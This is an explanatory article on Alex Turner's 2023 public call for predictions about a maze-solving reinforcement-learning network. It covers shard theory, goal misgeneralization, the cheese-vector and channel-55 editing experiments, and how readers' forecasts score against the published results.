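# Alex Turner's 2023 public call for predictions about a maze-solving neural network

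## The maze agent, shard theory and the questions Turner asked

In early March 2023, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a large AI safety readership, to predict the results of experiments on a neural network that steers a simulated mouse to cheese in a maze. The three had finished the experiments but not yet published them. Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes on the forum as TurnTrout, posted the call as *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a network produces its behaviour by studying its internal computations. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, holds that training gives an agent many context-dependent motivations rather than one fixed objective. The call became the first post in a four-post sequence, *Interpreting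 a Maze-Solving Network* (2023). The first results followed on 11 March, so readers had between six and twelve days to make their predictions.

### The maze agent and its training

Turner's team studied an existing network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained maze-solving agents to study how such agents fail when their surroundings change. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the later paper on the project, reports fifteen of these networks, numbered by the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training. The team mainly studied number five, called the maze agent here, whose training mazes always had the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. It is a policy network, which takes in an agent's observations and gives a probability for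 each action.

Every training episode began with the mouse in the bottom-left corner. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 tiles, and smaller ones were centred in a 25×25 grid with walls filling the rest. At each step the network received the whole grid as a 64×64-pixel colour image and chose to move up, down, left or right, or to stay. It has no memory of earlier steps. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and about 3.5 million parameters. The only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode.

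Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. PPO trains two outputs together, a policy head that picks actions and a value head that estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position. After each batch of play, the algorithm compares the results with the value head's estimates, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so, with a limit on how much one update can change the policy. The researchers discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away counted as about 9.05 instead of 10, which mildly favored short routes. Turner left the discount out of his list of training facts, and one respondent looked for it in the original paper but couldn't find it.

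By the end of training, the agent reliably reached the cheese, but this does not show what it had learned to do. It might have learned to head for the cheese wherever it was, or to head for the top-right corner and look for cheese once it got there. Both strategies would earn almost the same reward in mazes where the cheese is always near that corner, but the agent's behavior would differ between them if the cheese were elsewhere. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two tiles. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at an identifiable tile, which Turner called the decision square.

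Langosco and colleagues had used the same idea to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. They formally define a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and if, on average over its trajectories τ, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of policies with no goal. A mouse that walks straight to the wrong place meets the second condition, but one that blunders into walls does not.

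In their main maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed in progressively larger regions, from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained on larger regions found misplaced cheese more often, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The 5×5 agent, from the lower third of that range, sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the underlying idea to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. That paper rebuilt the task with simpler mazes and was still using it as a test bed two years after Turner's call.

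### One learned objective, or many

Langosco and colleagues described a misgeneralizing agent by its behaviour, as one that appears to optimize a different reward function, R′, from the intended R. A stronger hypothesis, which they expressly did not test, is mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that runs its own search for good outcomes, with an objective of its own. In the simplest version of this hypothesis, the maze agent has a single mesa-objective, one fixed goal that it plans to achieve in every situation, such as reaching the cheese or the corner. Its behaviour in a new maze should then follow from that goal and its skill at finding routes.

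Shard theory starts from the fact that when the mouse reaches the cheese, PPO strengthens whatever computations led to the moves it just made. Some of those computations push the mouse up and to the right, and others push it towards nearby cheese. Both kinds were rewarded in training, so both should remain afterwards. A shard is a part of the agent's computation that pushes its choices one way in situations similar to those where that push was rewarded. The theory therefore implies that the agent has several goals, that the situation determines which one dominates, and that someone who knows the history of rewards can partly predict which one will.

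Shard theory also concerns the network's internal structure. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), an essay from outside Turner's team, interpreted it to mean that a network consists of fairly separable circuits, each promoting particular behaviours. The essay contrasted this with a "one-big-circuit" view, on which every reward slightly alters everything and no distinct shards can be picked out, and concluded that interpretability research could decide between the two. Shard theory would therefore fail if the agent had a single objective, or if its network were too tangled to divide usefully into goals.

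In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope made the more general claim that the quantity used to train a system is different from any goal the system has. GPT-4, for example, was trained to minimize its prediction error, but he said it does not have that goal. The corresponding claim about the maze agent is that the +10 reward for cheese shaped the network without necessarily giving it the goal of getting cheese or reward.

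Turner applied shard theory to mazes in a comment under the LessWrong post *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*. He imagined an agent that starts on the left of a maze and trains with the exit at random places in the right half. It might have a "going right" component, which raises the scores of moves to the right, and a component that goes to red things if the exit had been red. The agent would competently go right when nothing red was in view and competently go to a red square when one was. Turner predicted that it would not just search for the exit with "a globally activated mesa-objective across possible contexts".

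The scenario in the comment closely resembles the cheese experiment. Turner may have written the comment before the project, since it treats the agent as hypothetical and mentions no results, but the text alone does not settle this. The prediction is also loose, because Turner described components the agent "may have" without giving a rule for which would determine its behavior when they conflict. He conceded that shard theory had not yet reached the stage of "precise predictions".

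### The questions

A complete reply to Turner's call for predictions consisted of four written answers and 45 credences, which are the probabilities a person assigns to claims.

Turner began with questions about behaviour that called for written answers. The first was "what will the policy do when cheese is spawned elsewhere?" He then asked which features of a maze would most affect the chance of the mouse reaching the cheese, how the learned algorithm might work, and what else the reader expected. No scoring rule applies to such answers, but they show a forecaster's reasons, which a percentage alone does not.

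The next six items, on model editing, concerned what an experimenter could do by reading or changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One was that, about halfway through the network, "linear probes achieve >70% accuracy for recovering cheese-position in Cartesian coordinates". A linear probe is a weighted sum fitted to estimate some quantity from the activations. Another was whether the team could cut cheese-seeking by 50, 70, 90 or 99 per cent while lowering the rate of reaching the corner by no more than a quarter, for instance from 50 to 37.5 per cent. A footnote ruled out the trivial method of copying in the activations from an identical maze with its cheese in the corner.

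The most demanding question concerned retargeting, which means changing activations so that the agent heads for a place the experimenter chose. Readers gave probabilities that this would be easy in at least 75 per cent of random mazes, for a range of destinations, with edits to at most 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of activations. They also gave a probability that it was not possible. The layer that the team mostly edited holds 32,768 activations, according to Mini and colleagues, so 0.01 per cent of that layer is about three activations. Turner did not specify whether the percentages applied to one layer or to the whole network.

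The theories compete most directly in a group of three statements whose credences had to sum to 1. The first is that the network plans, "in some reasonable sense", towards one single mesa-objective. The second is that the agent "has several contextually activated goals", and the third is that it has something weirder than either. The third option is sensible because a tangled network would not fit the other two. But the boundary between the first two is unclear, since an agent that plans over one objective giving some weight to cheese and some to the corner could fit either description.

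In three further questions about how legible the network is, Turner asked for credences that some of the influences on its decisions would be stored in an obviously interpretable form, that many of its channels (grids of activations laid out roughly like the image) would be trivially interpretable, and that an experimenter could change where the agent is trying to go without damaging its general ability to solve mazes. The last question bears on shard theory's claim of separable parts.

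Another group of questions compared the policy and value heads. The heads agree when the policy's most probable action leads to the available position that the value head rates highest, such as one rated 10 rather than one rated 5. Readers predicted whether "the policy will put max probability on the maximal-value action" at least 25, 50, 75, 95 or 99.5 per cent of the time. They answered for decision squares in test mazes, all positions in test mazes, and the top-right corner of training mazes. Turner linked these questions to his essay "Reward is not the optimization target", and frequent disagreement would fit its thesis that reward shapes a policy without becoming its aim. Langosco and colleagues had already found a similar disagreement in a different game, CoinRun. The value head gave its highest ratings to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable,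 the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases.

An appendix held eleven statements about distance, restricted to mazes that have a decision square and have their cheese outside the old 5×5 region. Ten of them have the same form. One, for example, states that, other factors held equal, the mouse will choose cheese over corner more often "the closer the cheese is to the decision-square spatially". The ten statements cover five pairs of landmarks, with the distance between each pair measured both in a straight line and in steps along the maze. Only the number of steps should matter to an agent that plans to collect discounted reward, since it can't move through walls, but both distances might matter to an agent whose pull towards cheese depends on how close the cheese looks.

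The eleventh statement gives a more mundane explanation for any effect of the number of steps. The agent draws its actions at random from its probabilities, so it has more chances to go wrong on a longer route. If it took each correct step with probability 0.98 and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete a 10-step route 82 per cent of the time and a 40-step route 45 per cent of the time, even if it had no preference for nearer cheese.

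### The design of the exercise

The experiments were already finished when Turner asked for predictions, so nobody had to wait years for a forecast to resolve, and no forecast could influence the work. His stated aim was to protect readers from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one knew all along, and the design suits that purpose. He also called it preregistration, which is a loose use of the term. In science the word usually means that researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data. Here only the readers committed to expectations in advance, because the authors already knew the results when they wrote the questions.

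Questions written with that knowledge can reveal part of the answer. The title of the call names the theory under test, and the definition of a decision square assumes that the mouse is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, which is a large part of the answer to the opening question. Researchers also tend to publish what worked, so the appearance of a study is evidence of success. Turner told readers to disregard that evidence and committed to sharing the results "whether or not they were impressive or confirmed my initial hunches". The promise helps, but it would have helped more if he had made it before the experiments, because readers had no way to know whether he would have issued the same invitation after a dull outcome.

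Turner asked people to post their answers publicly and before reading anyone else's. Independent answers are more useful than replies influenced by earlier ones, but he had to trust people to follow the rule, since every earlier answer was visible in the same thread. He allowed private documents but later added that he worried they would make it harder to know what the community had predicted. His own team had recorded individual forecasts throughout the project, and he promised to publish its answers in a retrospective. Withholding them kept them from influencing respondents, but it also meant that nobody outside the team could check at that point what its members had expected.

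Two of the model-editing items began with the words "We will conclude". One was that the policy contains at least two sub-policies in combination, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the corner. The other was that further training is a more promising way than editing to make the network more or less likely to go to the cheese. Some respondents objected to the wording. One asked what "more promising" and "we will conclude" meant, and another filled in the blank with "conclude what you want". The wording is defensible because no agreed measurement settles whether a network contains two sub-policies, while the authors either reach that conclusion or do not. But a forecaster who doubts shard theory and expects its proponents to confirm it should give the first item a high probability, which would then look like support for the theory. An outside judge or a stated criterion would have avoided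 this problem.

One reader commented on the thread to ask whether the team had also written down what they would expect if a given assumption held and what they would expect if it did not. Without such conditional predictions, the reader argued, people who turn out wrong can explain the error away and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. The call included no such items, which matter for a test between theories. Suppose a forecaster gives straight-line distance a 0.8 chance of mattering if shard theory is right and a 0.4 chance if the agent has a single mesa-objective. Finding the effect should then double the forecaster's odds on shard theory relative to the rival, and failing to find it should cut them to a third. A single credence of 0.6 that the effect exists is not enough to work out either change. The commenter admitted that conditional forecasts can get complicated, and doubling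 the length of a form that already had 45 blanks would have lost respondents, but a pair of conditional credences on two or three of the distance items would have been enough.

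## What the experiments found

Mini and colleagues published their first results in the March post on LessWrong, and their October paper added measurements. To avoid the randomness of single runs, the team placed the mouse on every open square of a maze in turn, ran the network once for each, and drew an arrow from the network's move probabilities. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. For example, probabilities of 0.7 right, 0.1 left, 0.03 up and 0.07 down give (0.6, −0.04), an arrow pointing almost straight right. In one maze the arrows led to the top-right corner even from a square three tiles north of the cheese.

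The arrows also show that in several mazes the mouse settles in a dead end well below the top-right region. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had mistakenly dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. Shortly before publishing, they concluded that the agent's goals include more than the cheese and the corner, though they could not say what else.

### Which distances predict the choice

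Videos of the agent suggested that it chose cheese more often when the cheese, the decision square and the top-right corner were close together. The team tested this with logistic regression, which models the probability p of reaching the cheese as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a feature of the maze and each b is a fitted weight. A negative weight on a distance means that cheese becomes less likely as the distance grows. The team used a version that penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of uninformative features towards zero.

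They fitted the model to runs in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. Starting from eleven features, they kept the four whose removal lowered test accuracy. The four-feature model predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3 per cent of test mazes, compared with 69.1 per cent for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. Because they also used the test mazes to choose the features, the 83.3 per cent is probably slightly too high.

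A commenter, Dan Braun, warned that even the signs of such weights can mislead when features are correlated, as distances in a maze are. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. If they were always equal, weights of −1 and −1 would give the same predictions as −3 and +1, and no amount of data could distinguish the two pairs. When the distances are nearly equal, the fitted weights depend on the few mazes where they differ, so chance can flip a sign.

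Statisticians measure collinearity with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. A correlation of 0.886 gives a factor of about 4.65, which roughly doubles the standard error of the weight. Two of the original features, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5×5 region, had factors of about 108 in a six-feature model, which makes their standard errors about ten times larger.

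In April 2023, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner published *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, a reanalysis that addressed the warning. From 10,000 runs they kept the 5,239 whose mazes had a decision square. A baseline that always predicted the agent would reach the cheese was right in 71.4 per cent of these. They tested the eleven features one at a time, combined the six that beat the baseline in a joint model, and refitted it on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only three features kept the same sign of weight as when fitted alone. The six-feature model was 84.1 per cent accurate, and a model with only those three features was 82.4 per cent accurate.

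| Factor | Weight in March model | Weight in April model | April accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −2.786 | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 | 81.7% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to 5×5 region | +1.326 | dropped | – |

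The evidence supported the first two factors in the table, which the team also tested by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed, the agent became less likely to take the first step towards the cheese. The extra chances to go wrong on a longer route cannot explain this drop, because the team measured the first step, not whether the agent reached the cheese. The cheese's distance from the top-right corner also mattered. The agent made a four-square detour for cheese near that corner in one maze but refused a two-square detour for cheese farther from it in another.

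There is much weaker evidence for an effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, and the March post listed it among its main results. In the April data, dropping this distance reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, slightly more than dropping the number of steps did. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer and Turner found no loss of accuracy from dropping it. It is also hard to build mazes that change only this distance, and the few hand edits they tried gave mixed results. They described their belief in the effect as weak, and Turner said he should not have made it a headline result.

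Mini and colleagues later fitted the three-factor model to thirteen of the networks that Langosco's team had trained, including the maze agent, using about 550 mazes for each. The two well-supported factors had negative weights in all thirteen. The weight on straight-line distance from decision square to cheese was exactly zero in three networks, close to zero in two more and positive in one. The penalty on weights tends to discard one of two correlated features, so a zero does not prove that the effect is absent. Still, Mini and colleagues are more confident in the October paper's main text, where they describe cheese-seeking as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, than in its appendix, where they say they are "more cautious" about this factor.

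The fourth factor's positive weight had puzzled the team from the start. It meant that the mouse was more likely to choose cheese when the decision square was farther from the training region, whereas the team had expected unfamiliar surroundings to weaken the mouse's attraction to cheese. One commenter suggested that a distant corner is less attractive, just as distant cheese is. But on its own the factor had a negative weight and predicted with 70.8 per cent accuracy, worse than always guessing cheese. It improved predictions only in combination with other distances, when its weight became positive. Grietzer and Turner could find no mechanism that matched this pattern and dropped the factor as a statistical artifact.

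### Subtracting the cheese vector

The editing experiments started with Turner's idea of running the network on a maze with cheese and again on the same maze without it, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first to get a cheese vector. The March post explains the method with an imaginary layer of two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the mouse is then elsewhere in the maze, with the cheese still visible, and the layer would normally produce (0, 0), subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the rest of the network computes its action probabilities from those numbers. The real vector comes from a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations.

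The team computed one vector per maze, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. At the starting square, the subtraction restores the no-cheese activations exactly, so success there would be trivial. Elsewhere in the maze, the arithmetic does not guarantee any particular result.

They measured the effect at decision squares in the 100 mazes generated from seeds 0 to 99. The median probability of moving towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of moving towards the top right rose substantially. The probabilities of other moves, such as standing still or turning back, changed little. Cheese-seeking increased noticeably in only one maze, by just 0.005. Random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so the effect did not come from disruption alone.

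Adding the vector had almost no effect, though it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more if the vector represented a general motivation to get cheese, as the team first thought it might. Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one place in the image from the network, while adding it only supplies information the network already has. This explains why the vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3 but worked in seed 795, a different maze with its cheese in the same position as in seed 0. Vectors often transferred when the two cheese positions were within about two tiles of each other.

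A more direct check compared the edited network in a maze with cheese to the unedited network in the same maze without cheese. The two behaved almost identically in seed 12 but differed in seed 7, so hiding the cheese accounts for most, but not all, of the subtraction's effect. One commenter pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the input pixels would trivially remove it, and that the same subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. If that is right, the experiment is better evidence of where the network processes the sight of cheese than of how it weighs cheese against the corner.

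The technique also worked on nearly all of the other fourteen networks. Turner had avoided looking at them, and gave an 80 per cent probability that it would clearly work on at least seven. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress, and the 2×2 network did so too rarely to show clearly whether the technique worked.

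### Channel 55 and retargeting

Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed most and noticed channel 55. Its activations are around +0.6 at the cheese's position and mostly around −0.2 elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero reduced cheese-seeking slightly but reliably and had no other visible effect. He and Turner found eleven such channels by eye among the 128 in the layer.

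The team used a resampling test to check whether these channels carry the cheese's position. They ran the network on one maze but overwrote the eleven channels with their values from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should change the mouse's course. Over 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by an average of 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26 per cent when it was elsewhere. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent.

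The cheese's position matters only for the selected channels, but the gap is small. The 0.88 per cent change also counts against the hypothesis, which predicts a change near zero. These figures were weaker than Turner expected. The team suspected that they had picked channels with a large influence generally, and that averaging over every square in a maze hid big changes at the few squares that matter. The October paper used a more informative measure, the share of 200 mazes in which resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed it in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for values from a maze with cheese in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, along with some other information.

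Turner guessed that moving the positive patch in channel 55 would change where the mouse went, but in his excitement he tried it before recording a prediction. The method is to choose a place in the maze, find the matching position in the channel's 16×16 grid, and set that one activation to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The rest of the network then runs as normal. The mouse often heads for the chosen place and ignores the real cheese, even though the edit changes only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The targeting is slightly imprecise because the 16×16 grid has to cover a 25×25 maze.

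The March post had no success rates, only the observation that retargeting worked better towards the upper right. Asked for numbers in the comments, Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top left and about 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right. For the October paper, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each square in turn, and computed

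P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes the correct step i on the direct route of t steps. P is the geometric mean of those probabilities. In 13×13 mazes its average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These figures are per-step probabilities, not the rates at which the mouse reached its targets. If every step had probability 0.647, the mouse would complete a direct ten-step route only 1.3 per cent of the time. The average combines squares the mouse reaches easily with others it hardly ever reaches, depending largely on how far a square is from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner. With edits to the seven most effective channels in 100 mazes, P was about 0.9 for targets on that route, below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it, and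 around 0.2 for targets farther away. The unedited agent also rarely visits those distant squares, and the edits raised P on average at every distance.

Retargeting also worked less well in larger mazes by this measure, although the team had the opposite impression in March. One likely reason is that larger mazes have more squares far from the route to the corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese through mechanisms outside the eleven channels.

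### The top-right vector and the last layers

Turner tried in January to find other vectors like the cheese vector, but failed. In late March he reported a second one, based on Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when an open path reaches the very corner of the grid. He opened such a path in a maze, ran the network on the altered and original versions with the mouse at the start, and took the difference in activations. He had given his first attempt at this vector a 30 per cent chance of working.

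Adding the top-right vector in the original maze drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, including in seed 0, where it normally stops well short. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes, and subtracting the vector did almost nothing, which Turner could not explain. Some top-right vectors also worked in other mazes, though one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, so the two influences are at least partly separable.

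In July 2023 a researcher outside the team found part of how the network turns the cheese's position into a move, which the earlier experiments had not explained. Several channels in the last convolutional layer signal directions. When the activations of channel 121 add up to a high number, the mouse goes up, and when those of channel 73 do, it goes right. If the cheese is in its training region and channel 121's total is high, the way to the cheese is almost always up. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95 per cent of the time when the total is high, but this usually takes it towards the corner and away from the cheese.

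The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but the test favoured the change, since the mouse seldom needs to go up to reach a bottom-right corner. In another maze, zeroing sixteen important channels at once changed many of the arrows, but the mouse still went to the cheese, so the information is spread over many channels.

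All these results date from 2023 and concern one small network, apart from brief checks on others trained in the same way. Later work on other games found different arrangements. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network with five convolutional layers trained on Heist, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. The same channels responded to every key and to the gem, but at different strengths, and no channel was reserved for a particular target. When no locks forced the order, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Vectors made in the same way as the cheese vector gave much poorer control.

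*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network trained to play the box-pushing game Sokoban has channels that store its future moves. Each channel is assigned a direction, and a high activation at a location means that the network will push a box there in that direction. The network is recurrent, so it can carry a plan from one step to the next, unlike the maze agent, which has no memory.

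## Scoring the forecasts against the results

Turner's team twice promised to compare its own predictions with the results, but seems never to have done so. Turner wrote in the call that the team would post its answers "later, in a retrospective post". In the March results, Mini and colleagues again promised a post reviewing their predictions. Turner's sequence page lists four posts: the call, the March results, the top-right vector and the reanalysis of the distance statistics. None is a retrospective, and there is no sign of one elsewhere.

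The readers' forecasts have no official answers. When a forecaster commenting under the March post asked for figures, Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to every question. He had "put in some so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found". This was a sensible way to hide the results, but it left some forecasts with nothing to check them against. Anyone who scores the rest has to work from the published experiments.

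### The public forecasts

Six readers gave credences for at least part of Turner's form, and another wrote free-form predictions with their own thresholds. The table shows a selection of the six readers' credences, in per cent, with the readers labelled A to F in the order of the thread.

| Claim | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits can cut cheese-seeking by 50 / 90 / 99% | – | 92 / 70 / 55 | – | 85 / 66 / 60 | – | 90 / 50 / 25 |
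| A linear probe recovers the cheese's position | 60 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| The team will conclude there are at least two sub-policies | 65 | – | 70 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Retargeting works with at most 0.01% of activations | 15 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 1 |
| Retargeting works with at most 10% of activations | 25 | 90 | 35 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Single mesa-objective | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | – | 80 |
| Several contextually activated goals | 40 | – | 60 | 20 | – | 15 |
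| Something weirder | 50 | 99 | 30 | 70 | – | 5 |
| Some influences on decisions are obviously interpretable | 65 | 99 or 15 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Goals are separable from maze-solving ability | 25 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 80 |

Not all of these forecasts were made blind. A had talked with the team "a bit" about its results and tried to reconstruct what they would have predicted without that conversation. D used an earlier version of the form, so the team had probably circulated one before the public call. The free-form forecaster must have written before 11 March, because they returned to the March post to ask how their predictions had turned out. B, C and E show no knowledge of the results.

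F probably replied later than the others. F mentions recent interpretability work on the game Heist, and the March post says "recent predictors expected" the network not to have a single goal, which fits A to D but not F's 80 per cent. F gave only 1 per cent to retargeting with 0.01 per cent of activations, which is close to the March post's most conspicuous result, so if F did reply after 11 March, they had probably not read the post.

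### Questions the experiments answered

The cheese-vector results largely settle the question of how far cheese-seeking could be cut. Subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at decision squares by 96 per cent. This is an indirect measure, because the question was about how often the mouse gets the cheese, and the team did not report how often the edited mouse reached the corner. Even so, B, D and F were almost certainly right to give a probability of 85 to 92 per cent to a cut of at least half. A cut of at least 90 per cent is also likely, but the data do not show whether it reached 99 per cent, the threshold on which the three disagreed most.

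The team concluded that the network has at least two sub-policies. They believed they had found parts that pursue cheese, and thought the agent had "some kind of top-right goal". All five readers who answered had given this more than even odds.

The answer is also yes for obviously interpretable influences. Turner's example in the question was a positive activation that represents where the agent is "trying" to go, which is a fair description of channel 55. B asked whether detecting the cheese counted, and gave 99 per cent if it did and 15 per cent if the influence had to appear just before the network's final linear layers. Turner later took the broader view when a commenter asked why channel 55 should count as motivation and not just as a belief about where the cheese is. He replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is would be part of changing its motivation to seek cheese.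 B's 15 per cent may also have been too low, since an outside researcher later found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal "up" and "right".

The written answers were mostly right about the mouse's general behaviour. Nearly everyone expected it to head for the top right and to turn aside for cheese under some conditions. C and D correctly expected cheese to attract the mouse more when it was near the training region, and this factor had the strongest support in the regressions. Despite having spoken with the team, A expected straight-line distance from the cheese to matter and distance along the maze not to, and the evidence showed nearly the opposite. D would have been surprised if the mouse found cheese in the "other two quadrants" more than 30 per cent of the time. But it found cheese in the bottom-right corner in 40 per cent of the 15×15 mazes that the outside researcher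 tested, and a corner should be harder to reach than an average square in that quadrant.

The mouse sometimes settles in dead ends well below the top-right region, and none of the forecasters clearly predicted this. F came closest, predicting an "awkward nash equilibrium" between the cheese and the training region.

### Questions open to argument

The retargeting question is hard to score because the edits had to work in at least 75 per cent of random mazes, and nobody defined success for a single maze. The edits were small enough, since changing one activation meets the 0.01 per cent limit and changing eleven meets the 0.1 per cent limit. The March post includes three mazes that the team did not select for impressiveness, and describes one as "not very retargetable". Two successes in three mazes are very little evidence of whether the edits met the 75 per cent threshold.

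No reader gave the 0.01 per cent version more than a 40 per cent chance, so they did badly if it is true. But their caution was right if it is false because the mouse cannot reliably reach distant squares. A had said that the task would be much easier if each position in each channel counted as a separate activation, which is how the team counted.

On another item, A, B, C, D and F gave probabilities between 55 and 95 per cent that a "substantial number" of channels would be trivially interpretable. The team found eleven cheese-tracking channels out of 128, or about 9 per cent. D had doubted the phrase and added an 80 per cent forecast that there would be at least five such channels. That question is better than the original because it has a clear answer, and the forecast was correct.

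Whether the mouse's destination is separable from its maze-solving ability also depends on the standard. The edits changed where the mouse went without making its behaviour incoherent, but they failed to send it to many squares, and the team did not measure maze-solving ability separately. C, D and F also gave probabilities of 60, 70 and 95 per cent that the team would conclude further training was more promising than editing. The March post's enthusiasm for editing suggests the opposite, but the team never published a comparison.

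### Questions without published answers

The team does not seem to have published its linear-probe or value-head results. In the March post, the team said it was "excited to release" Mini's work on how often the policy and value heads agree and Monte MacDiarmid's work on probes, but neither appears in the later posts of the sequence. Channel 55 makes it very likely that a probe could locate the cheese at least roughly, but this does not show that one passed 70 per cent, and Turner had not said how close an estimate must be to count as accurate. There is also no result for the free-form forecaster's more specific prediction, which gave 80 per cent to a probe that recovers the exact location more than 90 per cent of the time in mazes of every size.

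The missing value-head results are a bigger loss, because they cover 15 of the form's 45 credences and the readers disagreed sharply. B put the chance that the heads agree on at least three-quarters of decision squares at 85 per cent, while C put it at only 20 per cent. A's answers for the same squares were 30, 45, 20, 4 and 1 per cent for thresholds of 25, 50, 75, 95 and 99.5 per cent. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because the heads cannot be more likely to agree on at least half the squares than on at least a quarter. They sum to 100, so A probably divided the range into separate bands. Even if the results had been published, someone would have had to decide how to read A's answers before scoring them.

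Nobody has published a test of whether the team could easily retrain the network into a pure cheese-seeker with under 10 per cent of the original computing power, either. D and F put the probability at 85 and 80 per cent, while B put it at 0.001 per cent, arguing that someone could always confuse the agent with a wider range of mazes. B seems to have taken "pure" much more strictly than the others.

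### One objective, several goals or something weirder

Four readers gave complete answers to the three-way question about the agent's goals. The Brier score for such an answer is

(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

where each p is a credence and each o is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and a forecaster who puts a third on each option scores 0.67. If "several contextually activated goals" is correct, A's credences of 10, 40 and 50 per cent score 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.62.

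| Forecaster | Single / several / weirder | Score if single | Score if several | Score if weirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 40 / 50 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| C | 10 / 60 / 30 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| D | 10 / 20 / 70 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| F | 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.07 | 1.37 | 1.57 |

C scores best if the answer is "several", and D scores best if it is "something weirder". F scores worst in both cases. B's forecast is incomplete because B wrote that the middle option "depends on your definition", but B's 99 per cent on "weirder" would score close to 0 or close to 2, depending on the answer.

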